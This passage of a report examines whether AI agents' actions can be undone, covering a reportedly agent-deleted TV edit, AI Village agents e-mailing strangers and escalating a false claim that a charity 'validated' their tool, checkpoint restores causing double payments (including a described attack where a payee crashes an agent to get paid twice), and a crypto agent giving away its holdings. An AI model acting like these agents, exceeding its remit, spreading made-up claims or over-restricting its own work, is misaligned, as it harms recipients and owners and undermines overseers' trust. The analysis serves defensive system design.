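An AI agent may not have caused the most costly of these losses. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared from the production company Mastiff's server. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season.

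TV4 disputes this. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's spokesman first blamed a technical failure. Its program director then said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Later that day, TV4 said its inquiry had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. Human error could include giving a program too much access, but neither company has published enough to show what happened.

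The backup should have restored the files, whoever deleted them. Aftonbladet's source, quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, put the loss at several hundred days of work. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can make the season again. By this report's definitions, that is closer to compensation than to rollback, because editors will have to repeat their decisions and the result will differ from the lost version. The work required is large but bounded.

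### The four conditions in each case

The table applies the recoverability test to each loss.

| Case | Enough time? | Saved state survived? | Owner could restore it? | Outsiders acted first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No, the API had no undo window | Yes, but it looked lost | No, only Railway could | Yes, people came for their cars |
| `DROP SCHEMA` | Unknown, depends on decoding the log | Only in the log, perhaps in part | Yes, with expert work | Not reported |
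| Replit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Television edit | Not relevant without a copy | No, the backup failed | No | TV4 moved the premiere |

Only Lemkin's case clearly meets the first three conditions, and he nearly missed the undo because of what the agent told him. The PocketOS deletion failed the test, but the company recovered its data because Railway held a copy that PocketOS did not know about. The recovery came too late for Saturday's bookings.

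Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so under Railway's new rule he could have reversed it himself before any rental firm opened on Saturday. He would probably not have needed Stripe, the calendars or the e-mails.

A 48-hour window helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. The online shop whose order table disappeared at six on a Friday evening did not find out until nine on Monday morning. If its agent had deleted the whole volume on Railway, the window would have closed at six on Sunday evening, 15 hours before anyone noticed.

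## Messages an agent has already sent

Railway can give its customers 48 hours to undo a deletion because the data stays on Railway's own disks. An e-mail goes to someone else's computer, so its sender has no comparable period in which to recall it. Agents can easily send e-mail, and in December 2025 a group of them sent unsolicited messages to hundreds of people.

### The AI Village e-mails

AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a non-profit. The staff set a goal for AI models from several companies, each with its own computer, internet connection and Google account. On Monday 22 December the staff asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

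According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record of the week, several agents chose to send thank-you e-mails. Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The agents sent hundreds in all, mainly to programmers and educators, but the record gives no exact total. A model wrote the record's narrative, and the staff warn that it may contain inaccuracies.

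The agents confirmed that each message had gone out by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the message in the Sent folder, but they did not check whether anyone wanted it. Most recipients never answered, and the record includes one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair caning business.

One of the e-mails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed its history from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). Opus found Pike's address at 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day by adding `.patch` to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals the author's e-mail address. It then filled in the recipient, the subject and the text in separate sessions and clicked Send at 18:43. The staff could have stopped the message during those six minutes,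 but nobody was reviewing drafts.

Pike had the e-mail open about four hours after it arrived, by which time the agents had probably finished their four-hour working day. He posted a furious response on Bluesky, and by the next day programmers were arguing about it on two forums. The agents were idle for most of that time. The staff could pause the agents, but they could not stop people from reacting to e-mails already sent.

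The staff banned unsolicited e-mail at 18:00 UTC on 26 December, nearly four days after Opus's first message and 23 hours after the one to Pike. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained. The record dates their complaints to 18:10 on 25 December, but according to the logs Opus wrote to van Rossum at 18:28 that day, so the agents probably read the complaints on the 26th, just after the ban. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said the staff added the rule because of Pike's reaction and because other people's reactions were more negative than expected. The staff therefore acted on the recipients' reactions rather than on any check of their own.

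AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an earlier warning, two weeks in autumn 2025 when Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists. Most of these contained errors or made-up claims. For example, the charity Heifer International declined to use a tool the agents had built to check who qualifies for benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. The agents repeated the claim of validation to other charities in stronger and stronger forms, until one said that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The staff's accounts report no such errors in the December e-mails, but people resented receiving those at all.

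Only a few dozen of the autumn e-mails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. In Perrow's terms, this was a buffer that existed by luck. It disappeared when Opus learned how to find real addresses, which coupled the pipeline more tightly to the outside world. After the Pike e-mail, Binksmith wrote that the staff "probably should have made this prompt change sooner".

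In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky lists both waves among the cases where oversight proved necessary. She also cautions that the project shows what agents can do but not how often they do it.

### Why the sender cannot take an e-mail back

To deliver an e-mail, the sender's mail server connects to the server that handles the recipient's address, sends both addresses and the text, and waits for a reply code. If the receiving server rejects the message, for instance because the address does not exist, delivery stops. If it accepts, it takes over responsibility for delivery, and the mail protocol has no command for withdrawing the message. Some office systems offer a recall function, but it is dependable only inside one organization, where the same administrators control both mailboxes.

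Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before handing a message over, and its "undo send" button cancels the message during that wait. The delay is a very short version of the outbox in Cordon, and it suits a person who notices a missing attachment as soon as they click Send. It would not have helped in AI Village, where nobody objected to the e-mails until hours or days later.

Chat messages and public posts differ in that the sender can usually delete them. Deleting removes the copy on that service, but not notifications already sent, other people's screenshots, or what readers remember. GitHub, for example, e-mails new comments to people who follow a discussion, and those e-mails remain after the author deletes the comment. On 26 December some of the agents switched from e-mail to preparing contributions to open-source projects, and 37 minutes after the first ban the staff extended it to GitHub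 comments and pull requests.

An e-mail fails two conditions of the recoverability test as soon as the receiving server accepts it, because the undo window has closed and the agent's owner has no authority over the recipient's mailbox. The condition that no outsider has acted may hold for a while longer, and a correction has to arrive before it fails.

### What a correction can repair

The registry rates a sent message as irreversible (R4). Whether a correction can make up for it depends on what was wrong with the message.

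A correction works best on a false statement. Suppose the online shop's agent e-mails 400 customers a code for 50% off when the shop meant 5%. Half of the customers read the e-mail within three hours, and half of the rest read it in each three hours after that. If the staff notice after six hours, 300 people have read the offer, and a correction can reach at most the other 100 in time. If one reader in ten has placed an order, the shop has 30 orders to honour at a loss or cancel. The shop can prevent further orders at that discount by switching the code off, because the code works only in its own checkout, but it cannot switch off the e-mail that gave its supplier the wrong date.

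Corrections do little about disclosures. The shop can make a leaked password worthless by changing it, but it cannot change a customer's diagnosis.

Correcting a message that should not have been sent can add to the harm. To apologise to every recipient, the AI Village agents would have had to send hundreds more unsolicited e-mails, which the new rule forbade.

Even a good correction may not reach everyone who has the error. Willison's article quotes the AI Village staff as writing that the agents "sent about 300 emails" in autumn. The staff could easily edit their own post, which now describes these as attempts and adds that only a few dozen arrived, but Willison's article still has the older wording. A similar problem occurred inside the pipeline, where Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded in its memory both that Heifer had refused and that Heifer provided "social proof", and its emails kept repeating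 the second claim. A correction given to an agent therefore has to replace the mistake in its notes rather than be added alongside it.

People often take hours to act on an e-mail, which leaves time for a correction, but the recipient may be an AI agent. In *my bot pen pal*, Jones (2026) describes replies that arrived seconds after a newsletter went out, from an address at a service that uses AI agents to answer mail. If such an agent could also place orders or cancel deliveries, a correction sent ten minutes later would be too late. So when one company's pipeline writes to another's, the two can be tightly coupled even though each company can pause its own agents at any time.

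### Drafts, delays, limits and approval

Little can be done after a message is handed over, so most of the protection has to come before then. An owner has four main options, which can be combined.

| Choice | What it can stop | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only writes drafts | Any bad message | A person has to read and send each one | The agent has another way to send |
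| Holding period | Mistakes that somebody finds in the queue | Every message arrives later | Nobody looks at the queue |
| Limit on new recipients | The spread of a mistake | Legitimate mailings take longer | The first recipients are still affected |
| Approval before first contact | Unwanted messages to strangers | Work waits for the approver | The approver agrees without checking |

Octolane's *Approving actions* describes a queue where sales teams review e-mails drafted by agents. The queue shows which agent wants to send an e-mail, why, and the full text, and a person can approve, edit or dismiss it. Reviewing 300 e-mails takes ten hours at two minutes each. At ten seconds each it takes 50 minutes, but nobody can find out in ten seconds whether Heifer really validated a tool. To catch that error, the approver would need to see the charity's refusal next to the draft.

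People sometimes let AI text through without checking it. A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica asked ChatGPT about a blog post and ended up with paraphrases that looked like quotations. According to the reporter's apology, quoted on Slashdot, they got into an article because the reporter did not compare them with the original post. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the reporter was a professional writer who had the source at hand. An approver who has read a hundred harmless drafts that day is unlikely to be more careful.

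A holding period by itself would not have prevented the December e-mails, because the staff found out about them from recipients' reactions. If Gmail had held each e-mail for a day, the complaints would have come a day later, unless somebody had read the queue in the meantime.

It also matters what happens when nobody answers. Frontegg, a company that sells access controls for software, lets its customers set a time after which a pending request approves itself. If the approver is on holiday, that setting means the hold only delays a mistake. In AI Village, an unanswered request stayed on hold. On Friday 26 December, the agents asked Binksmith to approve a website where people could request help, and had no answer by the end of the day. The project runs only on weekdays, so the request had to wait at least until Monday. Such waits use little computing, since Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*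 describes approvals that can stay open for months without keeping the agent running. But a message can go out of date while it waits, for example if it quotes a price.

Limits on recipients are less burdensome because the first few recipients' reactions serve as a check before more messages go out. If each of the ten agents had been allowed only five e-mails until someone confirmed that they appreciated one, as the goal already required, at most 50 people would have received an e-mail in the first round, instead of hundreds. The limit has to count new recipients per day, not recipients per message. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) reports a sharp increase in promotional e-mails that seem to come from a prompt to find 500 people and write each of them a customized message. Each of these e-mails has only one recipient, so a limit per message would not stop them.

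AI Village later began requiring staff approval before an agent contacts a stranger. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the agent submits the recipient and the text through a request tool, and the staff approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to that person. They introduced this rule because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Binksmith does not report how many requests the staff approve or refuse. Replies are exempt, which avoids delays when the next step depends on an answer but also lets anyone who writes to an agent first get an unreviewed reply.

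The rule depends on the agents following it, because they still have their own e-mail accounts. Willison first thought the staff should disable those accounts, then realized that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail. The staff could enforce the rule by filtering the agents' internet access, but they run the project to see what agents do in the real world. Other owners may have no such rule. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, September 2026) reproduces two e-mails whose senders claimed to be AI agents. One claimed to have 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 under three rules, which covered identity, forgery and not claiming to be human but did not forbid writing to strangers.

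Restrictions can also go too far. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a 2026 post, reports that the project's GPT-5.6 agents have begun to limit their outreach more strictly than their prompts require. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, even though its goal was to contact other AI agents. The post does not establish that the staff's earlier ban caused this. At the online shop, an agent this cautious would not bother strangers, but it might also fail to tell a customer that a parcel was going to the wrong address.

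## Payments, and checkpoints that pay twice

A rollback can cause an irreversible action, as well as fail to undo one. If an agent pays a bill, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment, the bank has still sent the money, but the agent's records show the bill as unpaid, so it pays again.

### How the second payment happens

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe a case with a dishonest payee:

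1. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob.
2. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank completes the transfer.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob runs to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
4. The agent's framework, the software that connects the model to its tools, automatically restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.
5. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank has no earlier transfer under that number, so it pays, and Bob now has $1,000.

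Bob can repeat the trick for another $500 each time. The duplicates are hard to find afterwards because each has its own reference number and looks legitimate on its own.

Banks and payment companies normally catch repeated requests by their reference numbers, which works if the sender repeats the request exactly. A language model writes each request afresh, and rounding differences in the chips can change the text even when developers turn off random sampling. Ordinary software that draws a random reference number can also send a different one after a crash, so programmers save the number before sending the request. An agent may also change the payee's name or the payment note, so the bank cannot reliably spot the repeat by comparing the rest of the request either.

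Zheng and colleagues tested this with the Claude Code command-line tool running Qwen3-32B, an open model, and a simulated bank that checked reference numbers. They put a checkpoint just before the transfer. All ten runs that went back to the checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The restore therefore caused the double payments, but ten trials with the checkpoint in the worst possible place do not show how often this happens in practice.

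They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once. Their table lists at least 45 reported problems. LangGraph has the most, with at least eight cases of tools running again when a workflow resumes. Users of CrewAI reported e-mails that went out twice, and users of n8n reported repeated charges. The counts come from bug reports and forums, so popular frameworks may have higher counts simply because more people use them. A few of the problems are of a different kind, such as an undo in Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

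Replaying a log, as AgentRewind does, does not prevent these duplicates, because the agent decides afresh what to do after the checkpoint.

### Saving before or after the payment

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why changing when the framework saves doesn't solve the problem. LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each step of a workflow. In the paper's example, one step both paid an invoice and fetched the receipt, so when the receipt failed to arrive, LangGraph had no record of the payment. After the restore, the agent paid again under the same user approval.

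They then built 96 workflows in two versions, one that acted before saving its progress and one that saved its progress before acting. In every run they caused a failure between the two operations and resumed from the latest checkpoint.

| Action | Workflows | Went wrong when acting first | Went wrong when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |

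The payment and the checkpoint are in different systems, so a crash can always fall between them. If the agent pays first, it pays again after the restore. If it saves the checkpoint first, its records show a payment that the supplier never received.

Wu and colleagues forced each failure at the worst moment, so the table shows how bad the outcome is, not how likely it is. They also ran 1,735 ordinary benchmark tasks on five frameworks, restoring each run to a random checkpoint. Only 40 runs (2.3%) left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of. But few of these tasks used outside services, so an agent that regularly pays bills would have this problem more often.

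The restore also makes the mistake harder to repair. A saga can refund only the payments in its log, and if the log was part of the agent's saved state, the restored agent has no record of the payment it needs to refund.

### When a retry is safe

An agent can face the same choice without a crash when it sends a payment and gets no reply. The request may have failed, the payment may have gone through but the reply got lost, or the bank may still be processing it. Paying again is right in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

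An agent can check the account before retrying a payment, but the check can miss a payment that is still in progress. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks involving billing, e-mail, tickets and other services. When the payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and the same models created duplicates in 56% of runs.

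Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose one bank never received a payment request and another will process it in ten minutes. Until then, both banks show the same account history, so an agent that would pay again at the first bank within those ten minutes would also do so at the second, and pay twice. In one of Li's simulations, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The median was about nine minutes, but an agent that waited a full hour would still have missed about 13% of the late payments.

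An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry, and the receiver carries out only one request per label. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. If the same key arrives again with the same details, the service returns the original result without charging again. If the details differ, it rejects the request. An agent that rewords a retry but keeps the key therefore gets an error instead of a second charge.

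When Li let every service accept keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. A program that attached the keys automatically brought the share of tasks done exactly once to 99%. But when software between the agent and the service silently retried failed requests, that share fell from 72% to 50%.

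Newer models still make these mistakes, but less often. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) reports that, in Li's results for requests still in progress, duplicates occurred in 65% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% with GPT-6 Astra, while none of 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a retry is justified only if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without any effect and cannot take effect later, or if the receiver guarantees that the original key still protects the request. In their test, the prompt explained the key's guarantee, and GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, used the right key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed a useless key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 trials, used the useless one in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the useless key was labelled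 "Alternative key string" instead, Luna used the right one in 39. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were correct every time. The test covers four software tasks and no payments, but it suggests that ordinary code should choose the key.

The code also needs a rule for making the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a block of time. This rule can let a duplicate payment through or block a legitimate one. Suppose the blocks are an hour long and the online shop's agent pays a supplier at 9:58, crashes, and pays again at 10:03. The second request falls in a new block and gets a new key, so the supplier receives the money twice. Rewording the note on the payment also changes the key, which is the mismatch Wang and colleagues warn about. And if the shop owes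 the supplier for two identical orders, two payments in the same hour could get the same key, and the second would never go out.

It is safer to build the key from the debt, for example "supplier invoice 118, first instalment", and to store it where a rollback of the agent doesn't touch it. The shop's software records the key before sending the payment. After a crash it sends the same key again, whether or not the first attempt got through. This closes the gap that Wu and colleagues found in both orders of saving.

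Keys also expire. Liu and colleagues assume that the receiver stores them for 24 hours. If the shop's agent crashes at 6 p.m. on Friday and somebody restarts it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the old key no longer prevents a second payment. By then the first payment has very likely either appeared in the account or failed for good, so checking the account history is much more reliable than it would have been on Friday.

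For services that accept no key, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call has the same purpose as an old one, the program returns the old result without paying again. If the recipient or amount differs, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and their experiments tested only the attack. They acknowledge that the comparing model can misjudge a call or be tricked. They do not discuss what the program should return if the crash came before the bank replied, leaving no old result.

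### What each payment method lets the payer undo

How much a duplicate costs depends on the payment method. A card payment has two stages. The customer's bank authorises it, which reserves the money, and the merchant then captures it, which collects the money. The limits below are typical, and vary with the card network, the country and the reason for the claim.

| Method | Undo window | Who has to act | What the payer gets back |
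|---|---|---|---|
| Card, before capture (void) | Until capture, usually about a week at most | The merchant, or the hold lapses by itself | Everything, since no money has moved |
| Card, after capture (refund) | As long as the merchant agrees | The merchant | The price, usually some days later |
| Card, disputed (chargeback) | Often up to 120 days | The payer's bank, on listed grounds | The price, if the claim succeeds |
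| Instant bank transfer | None once the money arrives, within seconds | The recipient, who can refuse | Whatever the recipient returns |
| Public blockchain | None once the network has confirmed it, after seconds to about an hour | The recipient, who can refuse | Whatever the recipient returns |

Only a void comes close to a rollback. A refund is compensation, and it has costs. Suppose the shop charges a customer $200 twice and refunds one of the charges. If its payment processor takes 3% and keeps that fee on refunds, the shop loses $6. The customer is without $200 for several days, during which other payments may bounce. Li's benchmark therefore counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

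The merchant in this example wants to correct the mistake, but when an agent is the payer, its owner needs the cooperation of whoever received the money, and Bob crashed the agent on purpose. If the agent had paid by card, the owner could open a chargeback, but would have to show that two payments with different reference numbers were for one debt. After an instant bank transfer, the owner's bank can ask Bob's bank to return the money, but normally cannot take it back without his consent.

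### Lobstar Wilde

On a public blockchain, no bank can reverse a mistaken payment. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 worth of the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL) and told it to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers then created a coin named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million coins. On 22 February 2026, a user of the social network X asked it for 4 SOL, about $300, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send roughly that much but sent all 52 million coins.

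SolanaFloor values the transfer at about $441,000 when it happened. ForkLog (2026) gives almost the same figure, but for the coins' value after a rapid price rise, so they were probably worth less when the agent sent them. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, which is a better guide to what the agent could have raised by selling them all at once.

None of the reports mentions any coins being returned. The agent's wallet reportedly rose above $300,000 by the end of the weekend, but the increase came from trading fees and the publicity.

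According to Pash, the agent's session crashed because a tool's name was too long, which stopped the agent from saving its recent memory. After the restart it still had its notes and personality files but no record of the coins it already owned. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million coins for the new purchase and sent them. The agent's restored state no longer matched its wallet, which is similar to the cause of a double payment, although this was not one.

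This is the explanation from the agent's developer, and others have offered different ones. ForkLog reports a suggestion that the agent misplaced a decimal point and meant to send 52,439 coins. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misread request. Some users of X suspected a publicity stunt, according to an article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The blockchain's public records show the transfer and the sale, but not why the agent sent the coins.

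### What agent-payment schemes add

Since 2025, several companies have introduced payment schemes for agents. These schemes mostly control what an agent may spend, and the payment remains as reversible as the card, bank transfer or blockchain behind it.

| Scheme | What it adds | Does it limit the size? | Does it make the payment reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mandates, as in Google's Agent Payments Protocol | A signed record of what the user approved | Yes, if the mandate states a price or limit | No, but it is evidence in a dispute |
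| Capped payment tokens, as in the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe | Permission to charge up to a set amount, at one merchant, until a set time | Yes | No |
| Signed blockchain payments, as in Coinbase's x402 | A payment for an exact amount, made in reply to a web request | Only for each payment separately | No |
| Holds, such as a card authorisation or an escrow account | A delay between reserving the money and handing it over | Yes, to the amount held | Yes, until capture or release |

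A signed mandate does not by itself prevent a second payment, because a restored agent may still hold a mandate it has already used. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent regained a single-use approval after a rollback. A server that checked only the signature accepted the used approval in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected it every time. The party that accepts a mandate therefore has to record its use, just as it has to record an idempotency key.

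Spending caps can stop some duplicates by accident. If the shop limits its agent to $600 per supplier per day, a second payment of $500 fails. A $100 payment could still go out six times, and a duplicate sent after a weekend would count toward a new day's limit.

A transfer cap enforced by the wallet would have helped Lobstar Wilde more than a better memory. The agent was wrong about how many coins it had bought, so a cap it had to apply itself might have failed too. A wallet that refused any transfer worth more than $500 would have blocked the gift regardless of the agent's records. The limit would have to be in dollars, or change with the coin's price, because the price was moving quickly.

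Of these features, only holds give the payer time to find a mistake. If the shop's agent reserves $500 twice on a card and the shop compares its card holds with its bills every morning, it can ask the supplier to cancel the duplicate before any money moves. But the supplier decides when to capture the payment, and if it does so immediately, the shop can only seek a refund or a chargeback.

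## Software deployments, and a rollback that made the accident worse

Deploying code (putting a new version into live use) in stages gives software engineers time to find mistakes, and they can roll back to the old version if something goes wrong. A rollback usually takes minutes, and agents that run live systems have begun to do it too. At the broker Knight Capital in 2012, however, removing new code spread a fault from one server to seven others.

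### Releasing code in stages

Suppose the online shop has written a new checkout page. If the page has a fault, the shop can limit the damage in four ways, and many companies combine them.

| Method | How it works | How to go back | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging environment | The shop tries the page on a copy that customers never see | Discard the change | Faults that only real customers and real data reveal |
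| Release to a small share (canary release) | 5% of customers get the new page and the rest keep the old one | Send the 5% back to the old page | Rare faults, until enough customers have used the page |
| Two parallel versions (blue-green deployment) | The old and new systems both run, and the shop directs customers to one of them | Direct customers back to the old system | Damage to a database that both systems share |
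| Feature switch | The program checks a setting before it runs the new code | Turn the setting off | Faults in old code that stays on the servers |

As the PocketOS deletion showed, a staging environment protects the live system only if nothing in staging can reach it. The other three methods deploy the new code to the live system but keep the old version available.

A small release limits the harm while staff react. If the shop takes 20 orders an hour, the new page breaks every order and staff need an hour to respond, a full release loses 20 orders and a 5% release loses one. But rare faults take longer to appear in a small release. If the page breaks only one order in 50, a 5% release handles 24 orders a day, and the chance of at least one failure is 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴) after a day and 97% after a week.

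Coding agents make that week-long trial harder to keep. If the shop's agents finish ten changes a day and each one spends a week on trial, 70 unproven changes are live at once, and any one of them, or two in combination, could cause a failure. The shop can shorten the trials, but that leaves less time before a fault spreads, which in Perrow's terms is tighter coupling. If it keeps them long, it has to accept more unplanned interactions, which he calls complexity.

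### Why the old code comes back but the old data does not

Running a program does not normally change its code, so the old version is still exactly as the shop left it. The database changes all the time because customers and the program write to it.

Suppose the new version records prices in cents, while the old one used dollars. The new version stores 40 orders, including a $20 order recorded as 2000, before the shop finds a fault and rolls back to the old version. The old version reads 2000 as dollars and bills the customer $2,000. Restoring the database to its state before the release would fix the prices but erase the 40 orders.

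Engineers can plan for this by having the new version write cents into a new column and keep filling in the old one, so that each version finds the prices it expects. Once the shop deletes the old column, it can no longer simply return to the old version. Engineers can therefore partly choose how long a deployment that changes data can be undone, but they have to choose before the release.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

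Knight Capital was a large American stock broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router lost the firm more than $460 million. The router used fixed rules, not a language model, so the case is relevant to agents only because of how Knight released its code and then tried to withdraw it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, described the accident in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

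1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time.
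4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked, and no written procedure required a check.
5. On 1 August orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders.

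The staged release gave no warning, presumably because no orders used the new code until the exchange's program began. But from 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders. These produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

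Staff could see early on that unexplained positions were piling up in one account. But that account also collected positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. While the router kept trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders with the flag set kept arriving, and they now triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

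The SEC's order does not give the minute when staff began the rollback or how much of the loss came after it, so the rollback's share of the $460 million cannot be calculated from the order.

### A safety action in a system nobody understood

Rolling back to the last working version is a common first response to a bad release. The staff had reason to suspect the new code and could not know that the fault was in the one server without it.

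The removal worked well as an undo because it was quick, Knight had the authority to do it, and the old code was still there. But the recoverability test assumes that the earlier state is safe. Knight's old code was safe only as long as no order carried the flag, and the rollback did not change the orders. A complete undo would have restored the old code and also stopped the flag from being set. AgentRewind had a similar problem when it restored an agent's context but not its files, which was worse than not rewinding.

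The accident shows what Perrow meant by complexity. The flag had one function in the old code and another in the new. Staff had only indirect information, from e-mails that were not alerts and an account that mixed several kinds of position. Several small failures had to combine, since the missed server would have done far less damage if the counter had still worked or Knight had chosen a new flag. Perrow warned that added safety features cause accidents, and a rollback can do the same when people have misread the fault. More time would have helped the staff find the eighth server, but a faster or more exact rollback would not have.

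The cost of the confusion depended on coupling. Knight lost about $10 million on average for each minute it spent on diagnosis. It could not reverse a completed trade alone, because a trade has two parties, although an exchange may agree to cancel trades that are obvious errors. Otherwise, Knight could only sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, at prices its own orders had moved.

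Halting the router would have required less understanding than repairing it, because a halt works whichever version is at fault. It would have left customer orders unfilled, but it would have given the staff a pause that people in tightly coupled systems lack. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unexplained positions, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

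The SEC found that a second look at the installation could have revealed the missed server. Similarly, staff at Three Mile Island could have handled each failure by itself. This does not make a theory of complexity unnecessary, because it is harder to know beforehand which check will matter. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its recovery plans, and on Monday a trading desk went on using the test data to quote live prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that one system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, and the SEC criticised it for reacting so narrowly. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August 2012 accident. The SEC (2013) described this as its first case under the market access rule.

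### STRATUS: agents that may not leave things worse

Engineers can sometimes repair a fault before they understand it. They can restart a failing program, move its work to a healthy machine or reverse a recent change, and look for the cause later. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *STRATUS* and build on it with a group of agents, also called STRATUS, that repair live cloud systems without human help. It is designed for some repairs to fail, and it undoes those that do.

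STRATUS has four agents. A detection agent and a diagnosis agent can only read the system. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state. No other agent may change the system until the transaction ends.
2. It runs its commands.
3. It measures how severe the trouble is now and compares that with the measure at the start.
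4. If the trouble is no worse, the repair stays. If it is worse, or the system has crashed, the undo agent puts the recorded state back.

The severity score is w₁A + w₂V + w₃L, where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and each w is a positive weight. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. In two of the paper's examples, the score starts at 15 and the agent stops a service, installs a new version and starts it again. In the first, the score rises to 22 while the service is down and falls to 11 afterwards, so the repair stays. In the second, the new version is faulty, the score rises to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent returns the score to 15.

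Chen and colleagues prove that under these rules the score at the end of any transaction is no higher than when the trouble began, however many repairs the agent attempts. The agent keeps a repair only if it did not raise the score, and undoing a repair returns the score to its earlier value.

The undo is possible because modern cloud platforms such as Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, store a description of how the system should look and keep adjusting the system to match it. Restoring an earlier description therefore restores the earlier arrangement. The undo agent keeps a stack of the changes and reverses them from latest to earliest, without a model deciding which to reverse. STRATUS rejects or replaces commands that it recognizes as impossible to undo. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.

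### What undo added in the tests

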